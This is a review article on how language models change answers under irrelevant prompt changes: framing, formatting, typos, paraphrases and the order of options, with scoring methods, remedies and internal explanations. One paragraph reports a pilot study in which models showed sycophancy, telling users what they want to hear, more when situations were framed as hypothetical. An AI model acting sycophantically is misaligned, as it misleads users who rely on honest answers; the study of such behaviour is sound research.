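# Framing effects, prompt-format sensitivity and bias-like behavior in language models

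## What it means for a prompt feature to be irrelevant

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The prompt is everything it receives before it answers, including the question, any instructions or examples, the layout, the punctuation and the order of its parts. Since the early 2020s, researchers have found that models often change their answers when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter. Removing a colon or reordering a list of options can be enough. Some of these effects resemble human biases and take their names from psychology, such as anchoring (an estimate shifts toward a number mentioned beforehand) and framing (a choice changes when the same outcomes are described in different words).

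Suppose someone with $20,000 in savings asks a model whether to put $8,000 into a friend's startup. They could say there is a 60% chance the investment will turn out well, or a 40% chance it will not, and the odds would be the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models pairs of prompts like these and let them answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32.4% of cases, most often from "uncertain" to "no".

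The second wording contains no new fact, so it is unclear why the answer changed. The model might have answered differently on a second try even with the same wording. Any rewording might have changed its answer, or talk of failure might consistently make it more cautious. If the wording did affect the answer, we would still need to ask whether that kind of influence has anything to do with reasons.

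### How a model answers a prompt

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt, it computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The picking usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is

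*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. It answers "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question from 51% to 49%. The change would be hard to notice at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 every answer flips from "yes" to "no". In an experiment run at temperature 0, a flipped answer therefore shows that the most likely answer changed, but not how far the probabilities moved.

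Many experiments use few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples before the question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from an instruction, some solved examples and a new question, all in the same layout, and left the last answer blank for the model to fill in. The layout is therefore part of the pattern that the model continues.

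Conversational models answer directly. Reasoning models are trained to write out their working first, so their answers depend on that working as well as on the prompt. Some models can do either, depending on their settings. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) turned off reasoning in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that all six of their models would answer directly.

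### Irrelevant to what?

A feature of a prompt is irrelevant to a task when it gives no reason to answer differently. The definition has to include the task because the same feature can matter for one task and not for another. For example, two extra spaces at the start of a line don't change the meaning of a film review, but they can break a Python program.

Irrelevance can be tested in practice when a question has a known right answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count an edit as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. A language model judged samples of every kind of edit, and three expert annotators labeled the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information.

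Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for training models to be consistent across related prompts, give the same idea a compact form. They call it invariance:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*

Here *x* is a prompt, *g* is an edit and *f* is the model's answer. (If the model samples its tokens at random, the equation should hold for the probabilities of the answers, since single answers will sometimes differ anyway.) The equation doesn't specify which edits *g* may stand for, so someone has to decide. Pres and colleagues treat a user's stated belief as irrelevant to factual questions. That is reasonable for a quiz question from an anonymous user, but the same rule would make little sense if the user asked where to go on holiday.

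The startup question has no answer key either, so the test has to compare the content of the two prompts. An event with probability *p* of happening has probability 1 − *p* of not happening, so either figure gives the same information. Two annotators also read all 240 of Zhang and colleagues' base scenarios to check that neither version had harsher wording or an extra consequence.

Chandramouli and Gernand switched the description of a risky choice between what it would save and what it would lose, which adds no information. But they also let the models open cards with details about the options, most of which counted against the gamble. A model that moves toward the safe option after reading such cards may be responding correctly.

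Many prompt features are weak evidence, more informative than a stray space but less informative than a stated fact. Someone who types MY CHEST HURTS may be more frightened than someone who types it in lower case, and a model that sorts messages by urgency would be right to give the capitals some weight. A friend who asks "Thai or pizza?" may have put the favourite first. A teacher who asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 4,000 kilometres probably did not choose the number at random. A sensible reader would be expected to shift their answer slightly in response to features like these.

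A hint can be irrelevant because the rest of the prompt already determines the answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave models pairs of short word problems and asked whether Person B's total was less than, equal to or more than Person A's. Some prompts included a remark that Person A often spends more. That would be decent evidence if the amounts were unknown, but the problems state them, so the remark has no bearing on the answer.

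Randomizing a prompt feature is weaker evidence of its irrelevance than it seems. Chandramouli and Gernand randomized whether the safe option came first on every run, so position carried no information across the experiment. But the model receives one prompt at a time, and nothing in that prompt reveals that the order was random. It seems fairest to call a feature irrelevant only when someone who understands the task could tell from that single prompt that the feature gives no reason to favour either answer. Where this is doubtful, the size of the shift still matters, because a possible hint can justify a small change to an uncertain guess but not a reversal on a question with a plain answer. Even "will" and "will not" may carry a little information about what the speaker expects, which complicates judgments about human framing effects too.

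### Noise, sensitivity and directional bias

Suppose three models each answer four yes-or-no questions, 100 times in wording A and 100 times in an equivalent wording B. The table gives invented percentages of "yes" answers.

| Invented model | Question 1 (A / B) | Question 2 (A / B) | Question 3 (A / B) | Question 4 (A / B) | Average size of gap | Average of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
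| Noise only | 70 / 64 | 40 / 47 | 55 / 58 | 25 / 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Unsystematic sensitivity | 90 / 40 | 20 / 75 | 70 / 35 | 10 / 40 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Directional bias | 85 / 55 | 55 / 25 | 70 / 40 | 40 / 10 | 30 | +30 |

Noise is the variation between runs of the same prompt. With 100 runs per wording, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points on one question, so it can account for every gap in the first row. The second model is sensitive to wording, but its answers shift in different directions on different questions. These shifts cancel out, leaving its overall rate of "yes" at 47.5% under both wordings, so that rate alone would suggest that wording has no effect. In the third row, wording A raises the share of "yes" on every question, which is directional bias.

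With only one run per wording, we can't tell these cases apart. The noise-only model, asked question 3 twice in wording A, gives different answers about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.5). Sampling noise can be large in real models too. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling accounted for 33.7% of the variance in one measure, fluency, and the prompt for only 4.2%. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

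Setting the temperature to 0 does not eliminate variation between runs. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) relies on greedy decoding for fully reproducible output. But Zhang and colleagues, who also used temperature 0, found in a follow-up test of three models that repeated runs of the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% across the gain and loss wordings. That comparison is the one to look for, because it shows how much of the change remains after accounting for noise.

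Sclar and colleagues' results on capitalization illustrate unsystematic sensitivity. On one task, changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. On another, putting "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals raised it from 37.2% to 44.1%, so the results don't support a general rule about capitals. Paraphrasing can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4o's share of correct answers on questions that invite common misconceptions went from 56.6% to 55.8%. But a similar total doesn't show that the individual answers stayed the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested multiple-choice questions in six wordings each, and on average 15% to 30% of the questions got two or more different answers from the same model.

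The startup example is a case of directional bias. Of the 2,153 changes that Zhang and colleagues counted, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". So in at least 92% of the changes, mentioning failure in the prompt made the answer more cautious.

Shafiei and colleagues measured the direction of models' errors on problems with right answers. Their directional error for "more" is how often a model answers "more" when "more" is wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, this error was 82% when the prompt ended by asking whether Person A spent more, and 13% when it asked whether Person A spent less. The scoring could explain this gap, because it expects a comparison of B with A while the added question is about A, so a model that answered the added question correctly would be marked wrong. Ties avoid this problem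 because "more" and "less" are both wrong for a tie on either reading. The published counts imply that the model answered "more" on at least 55 of the 94 ties after the first question and "less" on at least 63 after the second. On at least 24 ties, its answer must therefore have changed to match the word in the question.

Scoring can also make a model seem more sensitive to its prompt than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares seven models across 12 prompt templates and traces much of the apparent instability to rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded unexpectedly. When another language model judged the answers instead, the variation shrank substantially.

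### Two readings of the evidence

Rational agency is philosophers' term for the capacity to form beliefs and choose actions in light of reasons. One mark of it is reasons-responsiveness, which means changing one's answer when the reasons change and keeping it when they do not. Experiments with irrelevant features test only whether a model keeps its answer when the reasons stay the same. A model that answered "yes" to everything would pass them all. To rule out such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues want any training for consistency to be combined with training for correct answers.

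Bypassing means influencing what an agent believes or does without engaging its capacity to respond to reasons. For example, secretly giving a juror a drug that makes everyone seem guilty bypasses this capacity, while showing the juror new evidence engages it. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges, such as putting the salad at the front of the canteen, count as bypassing.

On one reading of the evidence, prompts often work on models mechanically. An argument shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, just as a colon does, so its success is no sign of anything like reasoning. Some of the most striking evidence for this view comes from *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026). They searched for instructions unrelated to the task, built from personas, rituals or tone, and found some that raised accuracy and others that made a model keep choosing the first option. These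 instructions were selected for their effects on fairly small models, and the effects depended heavily on the model and test, so they show what is possible more than what is usual.

The opposing reading compares models with people, who also choose differently when a health programme is described as saving 200 of 600 people than when it is described as letting 400 die. Few would conclude from this that people are not rational agents. On this view, a bias is a flaw in a capacity that people do have, and a model with similar biases may or may not have that capacity.

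The disagreement depends largely on facts that tests of irrelevant features alone cannot establish. One is whether the same models change their answers when the reasons for an answer change, and how much more than when only a colon changes. Another is whether the resemblance to human bias extends to what causes the answers, since different causes can produce the same mistake.

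## Formatting and phrasing

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that removing the colon after words like "Answer" in a prompt could take a model from almost always wrong to mostly right, even though this doesn't change the meaning of the prompt. Researchers have since argued about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the way the tests score their answers.

### The search for the best and worst format

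Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar to generate many prompt formats with the same meaning. A typical field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join the fields, for instance with a line break, and number the options in a list, so the second option can appear as (B), [B] or II. The separators, joins, numbering and capitalization can change, but the wording of the descriptors can't, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Two formats are equivalent if they use the same rules and the same descriptors. If a new format renumbers the options, the instruction changes to match.

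The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. On one task, a model had to read a short passage and say whether the stereotype in it concerned gender, profession, race or religion. With colons after "passage" and "answer" its accuracy was 4.3%, and without them it was 82.6%. For these two formats the spread is

82.6 − 4.3 = 78.3 points

A third format with 60% accuracy would leave the spread unchanged, while one with 90% would raise it to 85.7. Testing more formats can therefore increase the spread but never reduce it. The low score is below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four labels, so the colons did more than make the model uncertain and seem to have pushed it toward wrong labels.

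Chance can also widen the spread in accuracy between formats. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% under each of ten formats, and its errors under one format are unrelated to its errors under the others. With 1,000 questions per format, the best score will beat the worst by about 5 points on average. In practice, a model makes many of the same errors under different formats, which makes the chance gap smaller, but a spread of a few points is still weak evidence that the format matters.

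Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. Sclar and colleagues' algorithm, FormatSpread, needs fewer because it treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, like finding the best of many slot machines without wasting too many coins. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for every format. In each round it draws one value at random from each range, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates that format's range. Good formats and little-tested ones therefore get most of the trials. Half the trials go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 51,200 answers, the algorithm came within 1 point of the true spread between the best and worst formats, while dividing the questions evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

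The experiments covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread across models was 7.5 points. The most prominent result was a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a search through 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The largest LLaMA-2 model varied more in a search of the same size, with a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The effect persisted in larger models, with more solved examples, and after training to follow instructions.

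The results don't provide a general rule for choosing a good format. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points, switching to a different format gave the other a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues also made two small changes to a format, one after the other, and found that accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would by chance. So someone who improves a prompt by changing a punctuation mark can't expect the next small change to help too.

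### How scoring can create sensitivity

These numbers depend partly on how the experimenters read off the model's answer. For most models, Sclar and colleagues used probability ranking, which picks the allowed answer with the highest probability. They didn't have GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so they used prefix matching, which checks whether the output begins with the expected answer. When they changed a single element of a format, accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 24% of cases under prefix matching but in only 11% under probability ranking.

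*Flaw or Artifact?* investigated this suspicion in September 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts. One benchmark asks questions about stories and scores each answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5. If one template led the model to write numbers as digits and another led it to spell them out, the score for this question would halve even though both answers meant the same thing.

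Probability ranking can also fail when the reply isn't supposed to start with the option letter. In one of the 12 templates, the requested reply is "I have chosen option [choice]", so the most likely first token is "I". Suppose "I" has a probability of 99%, "A" 0.2% and "B" 0.1%. A rule that compares only the option letters would record A, even if the complete reply would have been "I have chosen option B".

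On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under probability ranking ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Three students checked 3,600 answers by hand and mostly agreed with the judge.

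Better scoring can't remove all of the sensitivity to templates. In the answers that the students checked, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52% of graduate-level science questions did. The students judged the answers by meaning, so a rigid matching rule can't explain why a model was right under one template and wrong under another. Some of these changes may be noise between runs, but the others are real effects of the prompt that almost cancel out in the average. The 12 templates were ordinary paraphrases, so a search for the worst of 320 formats would probably find larger effects.

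In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about scoring. They tested eight small open models on 52 tasks, using formats like those of Sclar and colleagues. For all eight, accuracy varied more across formats when the model generated its answer than when the researchers ranked the options by probability. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the standard deviation was about 16 points with generation and 1.5 with ranking. They advise using ranking where possible.

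The two results are probably compatible. Seleznyov and colleagues marked a generated answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected string after some cleaning, which is the kind of rule *Flaw or Artifact?* blames. But their prompts included two solved examples, which showed the model what should come immediately after the word "Answer". The multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* had no solved examples, and some asked for a full sentence. Each scoring rule seems to fail when the prompt doesn't lead to the kind of reply the rule is designed for. Ranking also avoids a practical problem without solving it, since chatbot users get generated text.

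### Typos, synonyms and newer models

More recent models are less sensitive to prompt format, at least on average. On ten of their tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues measured an average spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 and 19.0 for two small open models. The two large models' spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks.

Brittlebench, the test suite that Romanou and colleagues published in March 2026, tests more than layout by applying 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy lost in percentage points, so a negative number is a gain. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the last column covers six Llama and Qwen models, run with and without solved examples.

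| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 3.2 | 5.5 | 1.6 to 4.3 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | −0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 to 8.2 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.1 to 2.6 |
| Paraphrases | 0.1 | 5.0 | −1.8 to 0.2 |

Typos lowered every model's score, but padding the prompt with stray characters lowered only the open models' scores. The scoring method may partly explain this difference. Romanou and colleagues ranked the open models' answers by probability, and some of the padding comes at the end of the prompt, just before the token whose probability they measured. The two commercial models had to reply with a letter, so differences in how they worded their answers are unlikely to explain their losses. GPT-5's loss of 5 points from paraphrases is harder to explain,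 because the open models hardly changed or even improved. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest it may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language.

A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This is less serious than it sounds, because some models were almost tied to begin with. When prompts included solved examples, two of the Qwen models had average accuracies of 55.96% and 55.97%, so a tiny change in accuracy could reverse their order.

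Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits. They give each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if not, then split the variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Variance between questions is large when some questions are easy and others hard, and variance within questions is large when the model answers the same question correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each. It always gets two of them right, always gets one wrong and gets the last right in half the versions. The total variance is 0.234, of which 0.0625 lies within questions, so the edits account for 27% of it. In Brittlebench, this share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. A share of a quarter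 can come from a minority of questions on which the model is unreliable, as in the example, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's accuracy is at risk.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models and found that changing a question's vocabulary lowered scores more than changing its grammar. They had a Llama model write two versions of benchmark questions, one with synonyms and one with the same words but different grammar, such as passive instead of active. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and new grammar by 1.64. The gap was narrower for questions about a supplied passage, where synonyms lowered a word-overlap score by 3.4 points and new grammar by 2.7. On open-ended medical questions, the losses were 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50.

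Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammatical structure. This conclusion calls for caution because, in their own example, the rewriting also changed technical terms. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, but the rewritten version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". Another option, "Expectancy-value", becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model was told to preserve technical terms but evidently didn't always do so. A psychology student who knew the theory by name might also do worse on the new version.

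Such errors could also explain why larger models lost more accuracy from synonyms on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on the other two benchmarks. A model that has learned the standard terms can lose accuracy when synonyms replace them. The smallest models had little accuracy to lose because they were already close to guessing, and one scored 13.3% before any rewriting. The ranking of the 23 models hardly changed on MMLU. It changed more on the other benchmarks, where one OpenAI model rose from 14th to 9th after the grammatical changes to the passage questions.

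Most of this research concerns questions with right answers. Alignment evaluations, which test for traits such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), could be just as sensitive to wording. A small pilot in mid-2026 gave 14 models 26 variations of seven base prompts, with 20 runs of each original prompt and 4 of each variation. The changes in scores were mostly inconsistent across models and traits, and they didn't reliably shrink in more capable models. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score varied more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy, especially in some older Llama models. A hypothetical question is arguably a different question, so some change in the answers may be reasonable. With so few base prompts, these results only justify further study.

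### Remedies

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several ways of making models less sensitive to format, using prompts with two solved examples as the baseline. Batch calibration was the most successful. It assumes that a format can make a model favour one label on every question, so it subtracts each label's average score over a batch of questions. Suppose a format gives "yes" an average log-probability of −0.3 and "no" an average of −1.5. On one question the scores are −0.5 for "yes" and −1.0 for "no", so the model would normally answer "yes". After subtraction they are −0.2 and +0.5, and the answer becomes "no", because "yes" scored below its average and "no" scored above its average.

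This reduced the spread significantly in six of the eight small models and raised average accuracy in all of them. But it relies on the labels being about equally common. If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", a tendency to answer "yes" mostly reflects knowledge, and calibration removes it. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label that common, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's.

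Template ensembles average the model's probabilities over several formats. They reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, since a single bad format can distort the average. A majority vote over formats worked better for GPT-4.1, where it cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points, and for DeepSeek V3, where it cut the spread from 4.5 to 2.8. Neither model lost accuracy. Voting doesn't require access to probabilities, but the model has to answer once per format. Another method penalized answers that changed when random tokens in the prompt changed. It had the worst average rank of the five methods on a measure of classification quality.

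Seleznyov and colleagues trained models on varied formats by fine-tuning a small number of added parameters. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread across formats shrank in only one model and grew in another. Adding an explicit penalty for giving different answers to different formats made both accuracy and spread worse than fine-tuning without it. These were light training runs on small models, so they don't show that more extensive training would fail. Having a model write out its reasoning didn't help much either. In Brittlebench, the most damaging word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 points without written reasoning and by 2.38 points with it.

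### What happens inside the model

Tokenization, the step that divides text into tokens, may partly explain this sensitivity, and Kostić and colleagues point to earlier research on it. Two strings that look almost identical to a person can produce different sequences of tokens, and the difference then carries through the whole computation. This explains how a stray space can have an effect, but not why the effect persists through to the answer.

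LLaMA-2-7B's last internal representation before its first output token still contains information about the prompt's format. Sclar and colleagues condensed this representation from 4,096 numbers to 100 and trained a simple classifier to tell which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks. A model could keep this information without letting it influence the answer, but performance tended to vary more across formats when the two strongest dimensions alone separated the formats well. The correlation was 0.42 with one solved example and 0.56 with five, so separability is related to sensitivity but far from fully explains it.

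Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be a model's internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning, and *y* the correct next token. If the representations are close together, then approximately

|log *p*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *p*(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log *p*(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability changes around *h*₀, and the second is the distance between the representations. If the steepness is 2 and the distance is 0.5, the limit is 1, so the probability can change by a factor of up to about 2.7. A model that moved equivalent prompts close together would have a low limit, so it would have to give them similar probabilities. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier clustered pictures of the same class in its earlier stages, but that language models moved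 equivalent prompts apart.

A high limit allows a large change in probability but doesn't cause one. If the two representations differ in a direction that doesn't affect *y*, the probability stays almost the same however far apart they are. The formula also becomes less reliable as the distance grows, which is a weakness in a theory about prompts moving apart. Still, Liu and Chu report that the limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of sensitivity. They also find that the template typically influences the model's raw scores more than the question does. This fits the success of batch calibration, which removes the shift a format causes across all questions.

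Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at how words combine to produce an answer in 50 open models. They hide some of a question's words and measure *v*, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. An interaction is the part of *v* that appears only when certain words are present together. In the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the interaction of the two words is

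*I*(green, hand) = *v*(both) − *v*(green only) − *v*(hand only) + *v*(neither)

If these four values were 3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the interaction would be 2.3. The same calculation works for larger groups of words, and all the interactions add up to the model's original score.

In one example, the question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which the question depends on, fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the tests, about half of the important interactions changed sign when the answer changed, and fewer than 7% stayed about the same. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

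The arithmetic may account for some of the hidden instability that the last finding seems to show behind stable answers. An interaction among four words combines 16 values of *v* with alternating signs. If the new template shifts each value by only 0.05, the shifts can add up to 0.8. Interactions among many words would then look less stable than those among few, which is the pattern Qin and colleagues found. The method is also better at describing which combinations changed than at explaining why capital letters changed them.

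Qin and colleagues identify four things that reduce this kind of sensitivity: fine-tuning on example answers, larger model size, solved examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture, in which every part of the network processes every token. All four mainly stabilize interactions among few words, which were already the most stable. The result for solved examples conflicts with Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that such examples often make models more brittle. But in Brittlebench's averages, the accuracy lost to edits fell with solved examples in four of the six open models, though only slightly in two of those four, and rose in the other two. The studies also measure different things, so a model's interactions could become more stable while it lost more accuracy to a misplaced quotation mark.

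## The order of options and of examples

The right answer to a multiple-choice question rarely depends on the order of its options. (The main exceptions are options like "all of the above".) The order of the solved examples in a few-shot prompt shouldn't matter either, since they show the same task in any order. But changing either order can change a model's answers. These effects could be very large in early models. They are usually smaller in current models, but can still be large when a model judges which of two answers is better.

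### Position and label

In a standard multiple-choice prompt, the first option is labelled A. A model that picks it too often could have a position bias, which favours whatever comes first, or a label bias, which favours the letter A wherever it appears.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how much accuracy differed between the most and least helpful orders of the answer options. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 normally scored 92.3%, but its score could fall to 84.2% or rise to 97.3%. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, could score anywhere from 24.6% to 98.7%.

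They chose these orders knowing the right answers, so the gap covers every question that a model got right in one order and wrong in another. A model that always answered "A" would have a gap of 100 points. A model that guessed at random among three options, and guessed again for each of six orders, would have a gap of about 91. A large gap can therefore come from either a strong bias or uncertainty. Someone who used one random order throughout a test would see much less variation.

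Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspect that the effect of order comes from uncertainty combined with positional bias. When a model gives its top two or three options similar probabilities, their positions can determine which one it chooses. One of their examples asks what most items in shops are, even when they are on sale. The models' top choices were "overpriced" and "expensive", and it is hard to say which is the better answer. The gap tended to be larger on tests where the models made more errors, which supports this explanation.

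Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate bias toward a letter from bias toward a position in 20 models. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, LLaMA-30B normally scored 53.1%. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and fell to 41.2% when every correct answer was at D. To find out whether the letter or the position was responsible, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one version of the prompt, so the options might run B, D, A, C down the page. In another version, they removed the letters and took the text of an option as the answer.

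The table gives results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU. For each letter, Zheng and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer had that letter. The imbalance is the standard deviation of these accuracies, so it is zero if the model is equally accurate for every letter.

| Prompt | Imbalance (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
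| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| Instruction that the options are in random order | 6.1 | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step working before the answer | 4.5 | 66.8% |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed the imbalance, even though each letter could then appear in any position. Removing the letters almost eliminated the imbalance, so GPT-3.5 seems to have been biased mostly toward particular letters rather than positions. Telling the model that the order was random didn't help.

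The results were less clear for other models. LLaMA-30B still had a pronounced bias without the letters. In two LLaMA-2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on two of the three tests, perhaps because a label bias and a position bias had been cancelling each other out. Some of the improvement could also come from a change in scoring, because without the letters Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole options in the open models.

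*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows the effect of such a bias on a single question. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered "A" in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. When "heat" was elsewhere, it still received 32% to 44% of the probability, and nearly all the rest went to whichever option was at A. "Heat" had the highest average probability over the four orders, so the model had some information about the answer, but the bias overrode it when "heat" wasn't first.

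### Order effects in current models

Neither of the 2023 experiments shows how often the models would have changed their answers without any reordering. In October 2026, Song, Zheng and colleagues compared answers with and without reordering in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. They put 1,700 difficult questions to six general-purpose models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all at low reasoning effort. Each model answered every question eight times in the original order and in eight different orders. Each option kept its label when it moved, so a preference for a letter can't explain a changed answer.

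GPT-6.1-sol gave more than one answer to 18% of the questions even when the order stayed the same. Across the six models, reordering increased the share of questions with changed answers by only 2.1 to 7.2 points, so most of the instability was noise. Order mattered even less on questions a model could already answer. Of the 487 questions that every model in the comparison first answered correctly, GPT-6.1-sol answered 98.4% correctly in all eight orders and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 96.1%. The weakest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, answered only 69.6%, but it was also the least consistent when nothing changed.

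Song and colleagues found much larger order effects in a different type of model. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, and several groups have built open imitations of it. When questions were repeated eight times in the same order, the imitations gave the same answer every time to at least 91.9% of them. But when the order changed, they gave wrong answers to between 23.2% and 64.2% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

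Results from similar models fit Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) first had a model rate each option by itself, so that order could not affect the ratings, and then presented the options together. When the order changed, the answer mostly moved among the few options that the model had rated highest. The answer also changed more often when there were more options, because the model was less certain.

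Some current models consistently favor options in a particular position. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model chose the first of five randomly ordered options 22.1% of the time, when an even split would give 20%. With 29,580 answers, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which tests models on finding places from images, describes the position bias of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as strong.

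A small overall preference can hide a lot of sensitivity. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that if every option appears equally often in every position, then

spread of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the options are reordered, and the skew is how unevenly the model chooses the option letters on those questions. If 40% of answers change and the skew on those questions is 10 points, the overall spread is 4 points. A model whose answers change on 10% of questions, with a skew of 40 points, has the same spread.

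Whether position bias can be detected also depends on the difficulty of the test. In *Bits or permutations?*, Tamba (2026) tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. On easier tests the models made too few mistakes for a bias to show. Finding no bias on an easy benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a model has none on harder questions.

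The unrelated instructions found by Batorski and colleagues can also create a position bias. Instructions about being first made models choose option (A) more often than the direct command "Always pick the first answer" did.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to judge other models' answers. The judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one. If it favours whichever answer comes first, the result depends on the order of the answers.

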